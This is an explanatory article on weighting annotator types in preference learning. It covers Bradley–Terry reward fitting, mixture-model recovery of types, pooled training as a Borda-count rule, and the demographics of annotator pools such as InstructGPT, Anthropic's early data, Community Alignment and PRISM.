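# Weighting annotator types in preference learning: by pool share, by user share, or equally

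## Annotator types and three ways to weight them

Preference learning is the stage of AI training in which developers adjust a model to people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many of these judgements to fit a reward function, which scores each answer, and then train the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

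Annotators disagree partly through carelessness, but also because they have different preferences. One wants a brief reply where another wants every caveat, and they differ more deeply on politics or religion. Standard RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's judgements and treats the disagreement as noise around a shared standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that if there is no shared standard, fitting the reward function becomes a way of settling a conflict between people, not just estimation.

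Some newer methods preserve the conflict between annotators by sorting them into types, which are groups with similar preferences, and giving each type its own reward function. The sorting uses only the annotators' judgements, not demographic facts such as nationality or age. A developer can use the reward functions to offer each type its own model, if that is feasible, but building a single model for everybody requires combining them, with a weight for each type. The weight can be the type's share of the annotators, its share of the model's future users, or the same for every type. The same preferences can produce a different winner under each of these weightings.

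### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual link between a judgement and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write r(u) and r(v) for the rewards of two answers u and v. The probability that an annotator prefers u is then

P(u over v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(u) − r(v))))

When two answers have equal rewards, annotators choose each one half the time. If u's reward is one point higher, the chance that an annotator prefers u is 73%. It rises to 88% with a two-point lead and to over 99% with a five-point lead. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that an annotator has a hidden utility for each answer, perceives it with random error, and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment.

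The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding a hundred points to every answer's reward changes none of the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, an easy mistake to make when adding several people's scores together.

Nobody observes the rewards directly, so the computer has to estimate them. It starts from a trial reward function, calculates how probable the recorded judgements would be if that function were true, and adjusts it to make them more probable. In the loss function that Halpern and colleagues give, each judgement adds log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. A judgement adds 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is two points higher, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the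 chosen answer's reward is two points lower. Fitting means finding the function with the lowest total loss, and confident mistakes raise that total most.

Training then uses the reward function to change the model. In the classical version, the model generates answers, the reward function scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of higher-scoring answers while penalizing the model for drifting too far from where it started. Under ideal conditions, the exact solution makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(β r), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities. When β is large, even a small difference in reward shifts a lot of probability, so Halpern and colleagues caution that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward function may grow in the finished model.

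Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. The reward can still be calculated from how much more likely an answer has become relative to the starting model. Methods for finding annotator types exist both with a separate reward function and with DPO.

### Recovering the types

A mixture model represents the data as coming from several annotator types, each with a share of the population and a reward function. *MiCRo* (2025), for instance, describes preference data as a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models, with a hidden variable for the subpopulation each judgement came from.

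We need to know each annotator's type to fit the types' reward functions in the ordinary way, but the types are hidden, and we need the reward functions to infer them. Expectation-maximization, a general method for data with a missing piece that Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin set out in 1977, handles this by starting with a guess and improving it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) adapts the method to DPO. Its algorithm starts with K copies of a model and a provisional share of 1/K for each type.

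In an invented example of the next step, three types of annotator, A, B and C, score three possible answers to a prompt, x, y and z. Type A gives x 10 points, y 5 and z 3. Type B gives them 2, 9 and 5, and type C gives them 1, 2 and 10. The algorithm's current estimate of the shares is 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C. An annotator of unknown type marks y as better than x. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a member of A would do so with a probability of 0.7%, a member of B with 99.9% and a member of C with 73%. Multiplying each probability by the type's share and rescaling the results to add up to one gives a 72% probability that the annotator belongs to B, 26% to C and 2% to A.

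The first judgement nearly rules out the largest type but does not distinguish B from C. The same annotator then marks y as better than z. The probability of this judgement is 88% for type A, 98% for type B and about 0.03% for type C. After the second judgement, the probability that the annotator is type B is 98%.

The algorithm does this for every annotator, which completes the expectation step. In the maximization step, it sets each type's share to the average probability, across all annotators, of belonging to that type. It also refits each type's reward function (or, in DPO, its model) to all the judgements, weighting each annotator's judgements by the probability that they belong to that type. An annotator who is 98% likely to be type B therefore counts almost fully towards B's function and hardly at all towards the others. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle, and each round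 makes the observed judgements at least as probable as before.

A cruder variant of the algorithm assigns each annotator entirely to the best-fitting type. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ran it on 60 simulated annotators, half from each of two groups with different tastes, and it had placed all of them correctly after the fourth round. This was an easy test, because GPT-4 played the annotators from written instructions and the algorithm started with the right number of groups.

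With real data, the developer has to pick or tune the number of types, K. The result also depends on the starting guess. If the K functions started out identical, every annotator would fit each of them equally well, and the procedure could never separate them. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough clustering of the annotators, but they acknowledge that the procedure may still reach a poor solution.

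The data must also record which judgements came from the same person. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), training one model on the average reward across user types requires at least a link between two judgements by one annotator. Without such links, types can be impossible to detect. If half the annotators have some reward function and the other half have its exact opposite, every pair of answers splits the pool evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. No number of single judgements from different people can distinguish the two situations. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this and propose letting each person choose among three answers instead of two as a remedy.

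They tested the remedy on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one judgement per user. When users chose among three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposed personalities. For the third, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Accuracy reached 71% to 77% when the true types were known during training, so much of the gap remained.

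A type's estimated share can be the fraction of annotators who belong to it (its pool share) or the fraction of judgements that come from it (its label share). Chidambaram and colleagues average over annotators, which gives the pool share, so someone who labels a thousand pairs adds no more to it than someone who labels ten. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) instead computes the type probabilities separately for each comparison. Averaging those would give the label share, and annotators who label more pairs would raise their type's share.

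### A share is not yet a weight

What comes out of all this is K reward functions and K estimated pool shares. To rank answers for a single model one adds the functions up:

W(u) = w_1 r_1(u) + w_2 r_2(u) + … + w_K r_K(u)

Here r_k(u) is the reward that type k gives to answer u, and w_k is the welfare weight of type k. The weights are at least zero and sum to one.

Adding utilities is itself a choice, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) justify in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and if society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave them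 as a free parameter in their own mathematics.

The candidates are these:

- The pool share of type k is the fraction of annotators who belong to it. The mixture model supplies an estimate.
- The user share is the fraction of the intended user population that belongs to type k. Preference data do not contain it, and the developer needs some other source.
- Equal weighting gives every type 1/K, whatever its size, so that the weight depends on how many types the developer has fitted.

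A welfare weight is a decision about how much a group's preferences should count in a model that other people will use. A pool share is an estimate of the group's share of the people who happened to do the labelling. That estimate can be right or wrong, and more data will improve it, but more data won't settle how much the group should count. Pool shares are still tempting to use as welfare weights because the fitting procedure has already produced them, both sets contain K numbers that sum to one, and many texts call both "weights".

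In another experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls to simulate a pool of annotators that was 35% Pakistani, 30% Mexican, 20% Indonesian and 15% British. A perfect mixture model would recover exactly these shares. But Indonesia has more people than any of the other three countries, so the shares would be strange weights for a model meant to serve all four populations, and no one could tell this from the data.

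Researchers generally treat estimating the types and aggregating their preferences as separate stages. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, list learning several reward functions and aggregating them into one model as distinct challenges. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the types and then maximize the reward of the worst-off type, an objective that doesn't include the shares. Chidambaram and colleagues use different symbols for the estimated shares and the aggregation weights. The weights start at 1/K and grow for whichever type the current model serves worst.

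Even when types have equal weights, their shares of the pool can still affect how much they influence the model. In the simplified algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues propose for the aggregation step, the weight on each annotator's data is an average of the type weights, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. The algorithm starts with a weight of 1/K for every type, so every annotator gets the same weight. This is ordinary training on the whole pool, where a type with seven times as many annotators supplies seven times as much data if all annotators label equally often.

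The application can also determine the weights, instead of a headcount, as in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a tutoring assistant for guided practice whose developer gives extra weight to students who prefer Socratic questions to brief answers. These weights determine whose preferences get scarce human labels and whose get AI-generated ones, so they affect the quality of the training data and only indirectly the choice between answers. The same arithmetic still applies. If a tenth of the people count double, their group holds about 18% of the total weight. Without such a priority, every person counts the same, and a group's weight is its share of the people in the data.

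Pooled training, which fits one reward function to all judgements together, weights annotator types even when the developer never fits any types and nobody has chosen the weights. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens standard reward learning to a hidden social welfare function.

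### The same preferences, three winners

In the invented example, types A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the annotators, as before, and 45%, 35% and 20% of the intended users. With pool shares as weights, answer x scores 0.70 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 = 7.5. The other sums work the same way.

| Answer | Reward from A | Reward from B | Reward from C | W with pool shares (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | W with user shares (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | W with equal weights (1/3 each) |
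|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | 1 | **7.5** | 5.4 | 4.33 |
| y | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | **5.8** | 5.33 |
| z | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4.1 | 5.1 | **6.0** |

Pool shares select x, user shares select y, and equal weights select z. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three columns and the mixture model's estimates are correct, so the results differ only because of the weights. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, and all three columns could easily agree if the types disagreed less. The sums also assume that a point of reward means the same for every type, which Bradley–Terry scores do not guarantee.

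The example also shows that, in a weighted sum, a smaller group with stronger preferences can outweigh a larger one with weaker preferences, provided the difference in size is not too great. Type A prefers x to y by 5 points, B prefers y to x by 7, and C prefers y to x by 1. Answer x therefore beats y exactly when five times A's weight exceeds seven times B's weight plus C's. Type A is also the largest group among users, at 45%, but its preferred answer loses under user-share weights because 2.25 is less than 2.65.

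The weights also affect how decisively an answer wins. Suppose the starting model gives x, y and z with equal probability, and β is 1. By the exact solution for the trained model, it then gives x in 86% of replies under pool shares. Under user shares it gives y in only 46% and x in 31%, and under equal weights it gives z in 59%. If β rises to 5, the model trained with user shares gives y in 86% of replies, although y leads by only four tenths of a point.

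## How pooled training turns labelling shares into weights

Pooled training doesn't estimate each type's share of the labels, but those shares still affect the result, because a type that supplies seven tenths of the judgements supplies seven tenths of the evidence. A type's share of the labels can differ from its share of the people, and it doesn't multiply rewards as the welfare weights in W do.

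### One function for a mixture of people

Take two answers to a prompt. Let p_u be the probability that a member of type u prefers the first answer, and let η(u) be the probability that a judgement on this pair comes from type u. Someone who reads the judgements without the names will then see the first answer win with probability

p = η(1) p_1 + η(2) p_2 + … + η(K) p_K

Chakraborty and colleagues derive this identity for language models and show that minimizing the usual loss brings the reward model's probability as close as possible to p. They describe η as the relative importance of each type, although it only reflects who supplied the feedback.

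In the example with types A, B and C, suppose all annotators label equally often, so η equals the pool shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. Weighting each type's Bradley–Terry probability by its share, answer x beats y in 0.70 × 0.993 + 0.20 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.269 = 72% of the judgements. The same calculation gives 71% for x over z and 81% for y over z.

No single reward function can reproduce all three win rates. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 72% win rate for x over y means that x's reward is 0.96 points higher than y's, and 81% for y over z means that y's is 1.47 points higher than z's. Answer x should then lead z by 2.43 points and win 92% of the time, not 71%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models. If the three pairs appear equally often, the loss is lowest with rewards of 1.43 for x,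 0.92 for y and 0 for z. These imply win rates of 62% for x over y, 72% for y over z and 81% for x over z, each about ten percentage points off.

### Drawing a labeller at random

The errors cancel in one important respect. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the pooled model with a lottery that uses no reward model. For each query, meaning a prompt with two candidate answers, the lottery selects one labeller at random from the people who label that query and gives the answer that labeller picks. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the pooled model and the lottery have the same expected effect on every person's welfare. Welfare means the utility a person gets from the chosen answers, compared with what a coin toss between the two candidates would give them.

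The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, the model's errors average out to zero along every feature of the answers that the model uses. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, the errors must also average out to zero for that person, with the model giving them too little on some queries and too much on others.

The compromise above is an example of this cancellation. The pooled model picks x over z more often than a randomly drawn labeller would, and x over y less often. Over the three pairs together, however, both procedures give each type the same result. Relative to a coin toss, a member of type A gains 1.07 points per query, a member of B loses 0.31, and a member of C loses 1.54.

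The theorem assumes that utilities are linear in the model's features and that each kind of query is as common in training as in deployment. If half the training queries are about programming but only a twentieth of deployment queries are, the errors may not cancel. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the deployment distribution and that the chosen features may leave out things people care about.

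The result also applies to a model that picks answers with the fitted probabilities. Reinforcement learning can make the model's choices much more deterministic. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, scaling up the rewards helps people whose preferences agree with the model's and harms those whose preferences conflict with them. If the model in the example always chose the answer with the higher reward, A's gain would rise to 2.33 points per query, while B's loss would grow to 1.00 and C's to 3.00.

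If labelling shares are the same on every query and labellers always pick the answer they prefer, the lottery is a random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn person's favourite answer wins. This has its own drawbacks for welfare. Often the shares will differ by query, and then each query has its own lottery. Suppose types A, B and C supply 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 labels, and 1,000 of these 10,000 labels concern medicine. If the developer routes medical prompts mainly to members of C, who supply 600 of the medical labels, C has a 60% chance of deciding a medical query. C supplies only 400 of the other 9,000 labels, so it has about a 4% chance of deciding any other query. Its overall label share of 10% therefore doesn't describe its influence on either kind of query.

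The weights therefore follow, as Wojtowicz and colleagues put it, from who enters the labelling pool.

### Counting labels instead of people

Pooled training draws from labels, and some people produce many more labels than others, so an annotator type's weight depends on how much its members label as well as on who enters the pool. The usual theory ignores this difference in output. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the common assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, which requires every member to have the same chance of supplying it.

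Suppose a pool contains 80 annotators of type A, who label 50 pairs each, and 20 of type B, who label 200 each. Each type then supplies 4,000 labels. The pool share is 80/20 but the label share is 50/50, and pooled training depends on the label share. If the same people, with the same preferences, had all labelled equally often, x would have beaten y in 79% of the judgements. With the actual labels, x narrowly loses to y, with 49.7% of the judgements.

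Pay per task could produce such a gap without anyone intending it. Fast workers and people with many free hours earn more by doing more tasks. If people of type B like short answers and also read quickly, their taste will have extra influence on the model because they work faster.

Capping the number of labels per person reduces the weight of prolific annotators. A cap of 50 returns the label share in this example to 80/20, but the developer discards 3,000 labels from type B. A cap of 100 gives 67/33. The developer can also keep all the data and divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its author produced, so that every annotator counts equally.

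*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computes one of its statistics both by person and by label. It averages within each annotator first and then across annotators, so that prolific annotators cannot dominate. The results differed by less than one point per category from a plain average over all pairs. The choice between the two can therefore make little difference in practice, either because people label similar amounts or because prolific annotators judge much like everyone else. A developer needs annotator identifiers to check whether this is true of a particular dataset.

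Quality filters are harder to assess, because they remove labels for a good reason but may remove them unevenly across annotator types. One common idea is to keep only cases on which annotators agree. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score research reports, had several annotators rank the answers. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, and the cases that remained unresolved were discarded. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs right answers to score against, but the same rule would have a large effect on shares in training data. If 70% of a pool always prefer one answer and 30% always prefer the other, three randomly chosen annotators will all side with the majority 34.3% of the time and all side with the minority 2.7% of the time. If a developer kept only these unanimous cases, the majority's answer would win in 93% of them.

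Other filters estimate the reliability of each label or each person. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the comparison as it is, a weight of ½ removes its influence, and anything lower turns it into evidence for the opposite preference. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable and mainly corrects the minority that do not fit. This works if those comparisons are mistakes, but a careless annotator and a member of a small type can produce the same misfitting comparison. If the method fully reversed a third of the labels from a 30% minority, the majority's answer would win 80% of the judgements instead of 70%.

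*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a filter for judgements from a chatbot's own users. It infers how attentive users are from how often they favour the stronger of two models, assuming that casual users choose at random. A user who prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look inattentive under this test.

### Why a label share does not multiply a reward

Even with perfectly controlled label shares, pooled training would not compute the weighted sum W from the previous section. Suppose 70% of the labels come from people who prefer answer y_1 to answer y_2 by one point, and 30% from people who prefer y_2 by four points. The first group chooses y_1 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time. Answer y_1 therefore wins 0.70 × 0.731 + 0.30 × 0.018 = 51.7% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward function ranks it slightly higher. But the share-weighted average reward is half a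 point higher for y_2, since 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.5.

The two calculations disagree because one multiplies the shares by probabilities and the other multiplies them by rewards. A label records only which response a person chose, so the strength of a preference shows only in how consistently they choose it. Someone with a four-point preference chooses the same way 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change the data. If the 30% preferred y_2 by a thousand points, y_1 would still win 51.2% of the judgements. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar two-type example to show how large the error can become.

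Annotators with weak preferences, however, can exaggerate them. If the 70% always chose y_1, as though they were certain, its win rate would rise from 51.7% to 70.5%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels contain this kind of noise, any annotator can gain by answering more decisively than their real preferences warrant.

The three-type example shows the same discrepancy. Equal weighting of the rewards selected z, mainly because type C likes z so much, but pooled training selects y when each type supplies a third of the labels. Type C prefers z to y by eight points and type B prefers y to z by four, but both types choose their preferred option almost every time, so their labels nearly cancel. Type A's milder preference for y over z then decides the result.

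Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree, pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward function flexible enough to give every answer its own score. With equal label shares, y wins 60% of its comparisons in the example, z wins 52% and x wins 38%, so the pooled function must rank y first.

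The rule has an equivalent form for annotators who always choose the answer they prefer. It converts each person's utility for an answer into a percentile among that person's utilities for all the answers, then averages the percentiles over the population. A person's favourite answer gets the same percentile whether they like it slightly more or far more than the next best. In this form, a label share does act as a weight, but on people's rankings rather than their rewards.

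Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imagined chatbot that helps students apply to college. The developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer to read something else, while the poorer ones badly need the information. Including it gives higher average utility, but it has a lower Borda count than leaving it out.

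Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training can order some answers wrongly even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. The order is correct if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each, with some mild conditions on its shape. The Pell Grant case does not meet these conditions because people differ far more over the grant than over most other content.

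Discounting strong preferences also has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The weighted sum would do that, while Borda count limits how much any one group can gain from the strength of its feelings. So I would not call the discount a plain error, but a developer who believes that pooled training maximizes average reward is mistaken.

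Their experiment with real data pooled two sets of instructions instead of two types of people. For half the comparisons in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged which answer was more helpful, and for the other half, which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model fitted only to the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one fitted only to the harmlessness half. A model fitted to both did so in 25.1% of cases, though nobody had decided that this was the right balance between helpfulness and safety.

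Aouad and colleagues describe the discount as a weight on each person. They show that if utilities are linear and the differences between the answers' features are normally distributed, the pooled estimate points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. For a single pair, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. It is 0.197 for someone with a one-point preference and 0.018 for someone with a four-point preference.

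Their conclusion that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit seems too strong. The weight in their formula shrinks at about the same rate as the preference grows, so the product of the two, which is the person's actual influence on the result, levels off without falling to zero. The same happens in the two-answer case, where the 30% minority lowers y_1's win rate from 73% to about 51%, but no lower, however strongly its members feel.

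The sign estimator, which gives the paper its name, uses a loss that fits the reward function that predicts the winner as often as possible, rather than one that matches the probability of each judgement. If individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on every pair prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the method recovers the correct order. The 70/30 case is not symmetric, and there the sign estimator would go with the 51.7% majority and choose y_1, as ordinary pooled training does.

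Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas built from long survey interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini supplied each persona's preferences between chatbot answers. Ordinary pooled training disagreed with the personas' average utility on about 12% of the pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8%, although the data did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. An expectation-maximization algorithm of the kind that Chakraborty and colleagues use did better than pooled training when it fitted two types, but it got worse with three or five and never matched the sign estimator. Recovering types therefore does not guarantee a better estimate of the average when each persona supplies few labels, here five pairs at a time.

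### What anonymous labels leave out

Under Borda count, an answer's score also depends on the other answers in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common annotator types and three answers. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, pooled training ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, although no one's preferences have changed and the data are unlimited. The second answer has a higher average reward than the first in both cases.

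The paper then examines 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using rewards it estimates for each political group. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of them, about a fifth, and could change the top option on 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. A developer who generates more answers of one kind can therefore sometimes change the winner without changing the label shares.

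Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the proof to a wide range of preference models, including Bradley–Terry. In the two-answer example, the divided population chooses y_1 51.7% of the time, although its average reward favours y_2 by half a point. A population in which everybody prefers y_1 by 0.07 points would choose y_1 just as often, so anonymous labels on this pair look the same for both.

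Knowing which labels came from the same person makes it possible to tell the united population from the divided one. Suppose each person judges the pair twice, with independent noise. In the united population, 27% of people choose y_1 both times, compared with 37% in the divided one, because most of those choices come from people who consistently lean towards y_1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how widely preferences vary, and adds a correction for that variance to the DPO loss. The correction brings the trained model closer to the average reward but does not recover it exactly.

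Exact recovery is possible if one member of every type judges each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all agree on one answer rather than the other are the product of the types' separate odds, so the types' reward differences add up with equal weight. The method needs one annotator of each type because unanimity among randomly chosen annotators amplifies the majority. It discards a great deal of data, and the paper proves that, with more than three types, no method of this direct kind can use the disagreements and still be exact. The alternative is to fit a reward function for each type, average them, and relabel the data with the result.

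In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B, three simulated types preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test cases, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. With DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers could redraw the simulated judgements until all three types agreed, which is not possible with real annotators, so the improvement is little guide to the cost of collecting such data.

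A developer who knows which type supplied each label can also obtain the intended average from pooled training by reweighting the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can reproduce any weighted average of the individual preferences if the label weights can vary by query. In the two-answer example, weighting the two groups' rewards 70/30 puts y_2 ahead by half a point. Pooled training reproduces that lead only if the majority's label share on this pair is 50.4%, and a pair with different strengths of preference would require a different share.

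## Who labels preference data, and what changes when others do

If pooled training weights each annotator type by its share of the labels, the weights depend on whom the developer recruits and how much each person labels. The best-known early models were trained on labels from a few dozen people. Public datasets have since grown to include thousands of annotators, but a larger pool changes the weights only if the new annotators' preferences differ from those of the old ones.

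### The first annotator pools

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, had 40 annotators. In Anthropic's early chatbot research from the same year, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compiled these figures from earlier publications in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, along with the annotators' answers to demographic surveys. The last row of the table describes their own dataset, PRISM.

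| Pool | People who answered | Where they lived | Men | Under 35 | University degree | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US | 47% | 74% | 89% | 32% |
| Anthropic | the 28 main contributors | all in the US | 54% | 46% | 71% | 68% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 26% US, 23% UK | 50% | 50% | 59% | 65% |

The InstructGPT row is based on only 19 answers, so each person accounts for about five percentage points. None of the 28 people in Anthropic's group was over 54.

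Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons in the dataset Anthropic released. If the 28 main contributors made four fifths of these, they averaged about 4,800 each. Zhang and colleagues give the total number of annotators as 115, but Kirk and colleagues give 115 as the number of survey respondents in a related Anthropic study with 324 participants, so the total may have been higher.

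OpenAssistant, a 2023 volunteer project, had far more contributors, about 13,500, who wrote and rated 161,000 messages. Only 270 of them, or 2%, answered an optional survey about themselves. Among the respondents who came through the chat platform Discord, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. People who answer optional surveys may differ from those who don't, so these numbers are a rough guide to all the contributors.

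Even in a large pool, a few annotators can also produce most of the annotations. Kirk and colleagues report this for Aya, a multilingual dataset with 3,000 contributors from 119 countries, and they see the same problem in OpenAssistant and in Anthropic's data. The number of countries therefore doesn't show whose judgements a model would learn from.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, repeats the common criticism that preference data mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. All three pools in the table were well educated, but "Western" doesn't fit InstructGPT, where 58% of respondents were Asian. Annotators' labels also don't simply reflect their backgrounds, because developers often write guidelines that define a better answer. For example, an annotator in Manila who follows a Californian company's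 guidelines may express the company's preferences more than her own.

Even random recruitment would not reliably make each type's share of such a small pool match its share of users. In the invented example with types A, B and C, type C makes up 20% of users. If a developer recruited 28 users at random, there would be a 6% chance of getting two or fewer members of C, which would make its pool share about 7% or less. A type with 5% of users would have a 24% chance of being missing from the pool.

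### Larger datasets and undisclosed pools

Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A labelling company recruited the annotators and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

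The work is also spread much more evenly than in the early pools. The median annotator made 67 comparisons and the average was 65. If a few people had labelled thousands of pairs each, the average would be well above the median. PRISM's average and median are both about 19. Label shares are therefore probably close to pool shares in these two datasets.

The pool shares may not match anyone's user shares. Zhang and colleagues balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators on age, gender and ethnicity, but they avoid calling it representative because they did not match it on education or region. The five countries sampled also leave out most of the world, including all of Africa and East Asia.

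The dataset lets researchers see disagreement directly, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts and every judgement has an identifier for the person who made it. Anthropic's released comparisons have no such identifiers, so outsiders can't use them to calculate label shares or sort the annotators into types. Some datasets built from ordinary chatbot users' ratings, such as Chatbot Arena, contain no demographic information about those users.

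Even less is public about the commercial models that most people use. Kirk and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies with popular products increasingly keep their feedback data to themselves. To work out how much weight each annotator type had in such a model, an outsider would need to know how many labels each person supplied, on which kinds of prompt, and what the developer filtered out afterwards, as well as having a demographic summary.

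Using a varied pool of annotators has little effect if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose the model in the invented example never generates answer z, so annotators compare only x and y. Members of B almost always choose y, and members of C choose it 73% of the time. The data don't show C's strong preference for z, and its members look like members of B with a weaker preference for y.

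Zhang and colleagues found this problem in real models. They looked for answers that express traditional values, such as religious belief, or "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security. When a model generated four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

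Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model each kind of value, using GPT-4o as the judge to pick the preferred answers. With ordinary candidate answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original model on the target value about half the time, no better than chance. With the more diverse candidates, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge made mistakes, matching hand labels in 86% of test comparisons about traditional values and 78% of those about survival values. But the researchers used the same judge for both sets of candidates, so the difference in results probably comes from the candidates rather than the judge.

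### The PRISM study

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to link every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The participants first answered a survey about themselves and how a chatbot should behave. Then 1,396 of them had a total of 8,011 conversations with chatbots.

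The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about a subject that divides people in their community. Up to four models, chosen at random from 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all since replaced by newer ones.

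The sample is less global than the number of countries suggests. Many countries had only one participant, while nearly half of all participants lived in the United States or Britain. Only 2% were Muslim and 0.3% Hindu. Every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel. For the United States and Britain, however, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of at least 300 people that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

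The ranking of the 21 models is based on an imagined group that starts with one model and repeatedly considers a randomly chosen challenger. The group switches with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. Over many rounds, the group spends more time with the models it prefers, and each model's score is the time spent with it.

The model ranking changed depending on where the raters were born. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants born in the United States than it did overall. The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places among those born in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those born in Africa.

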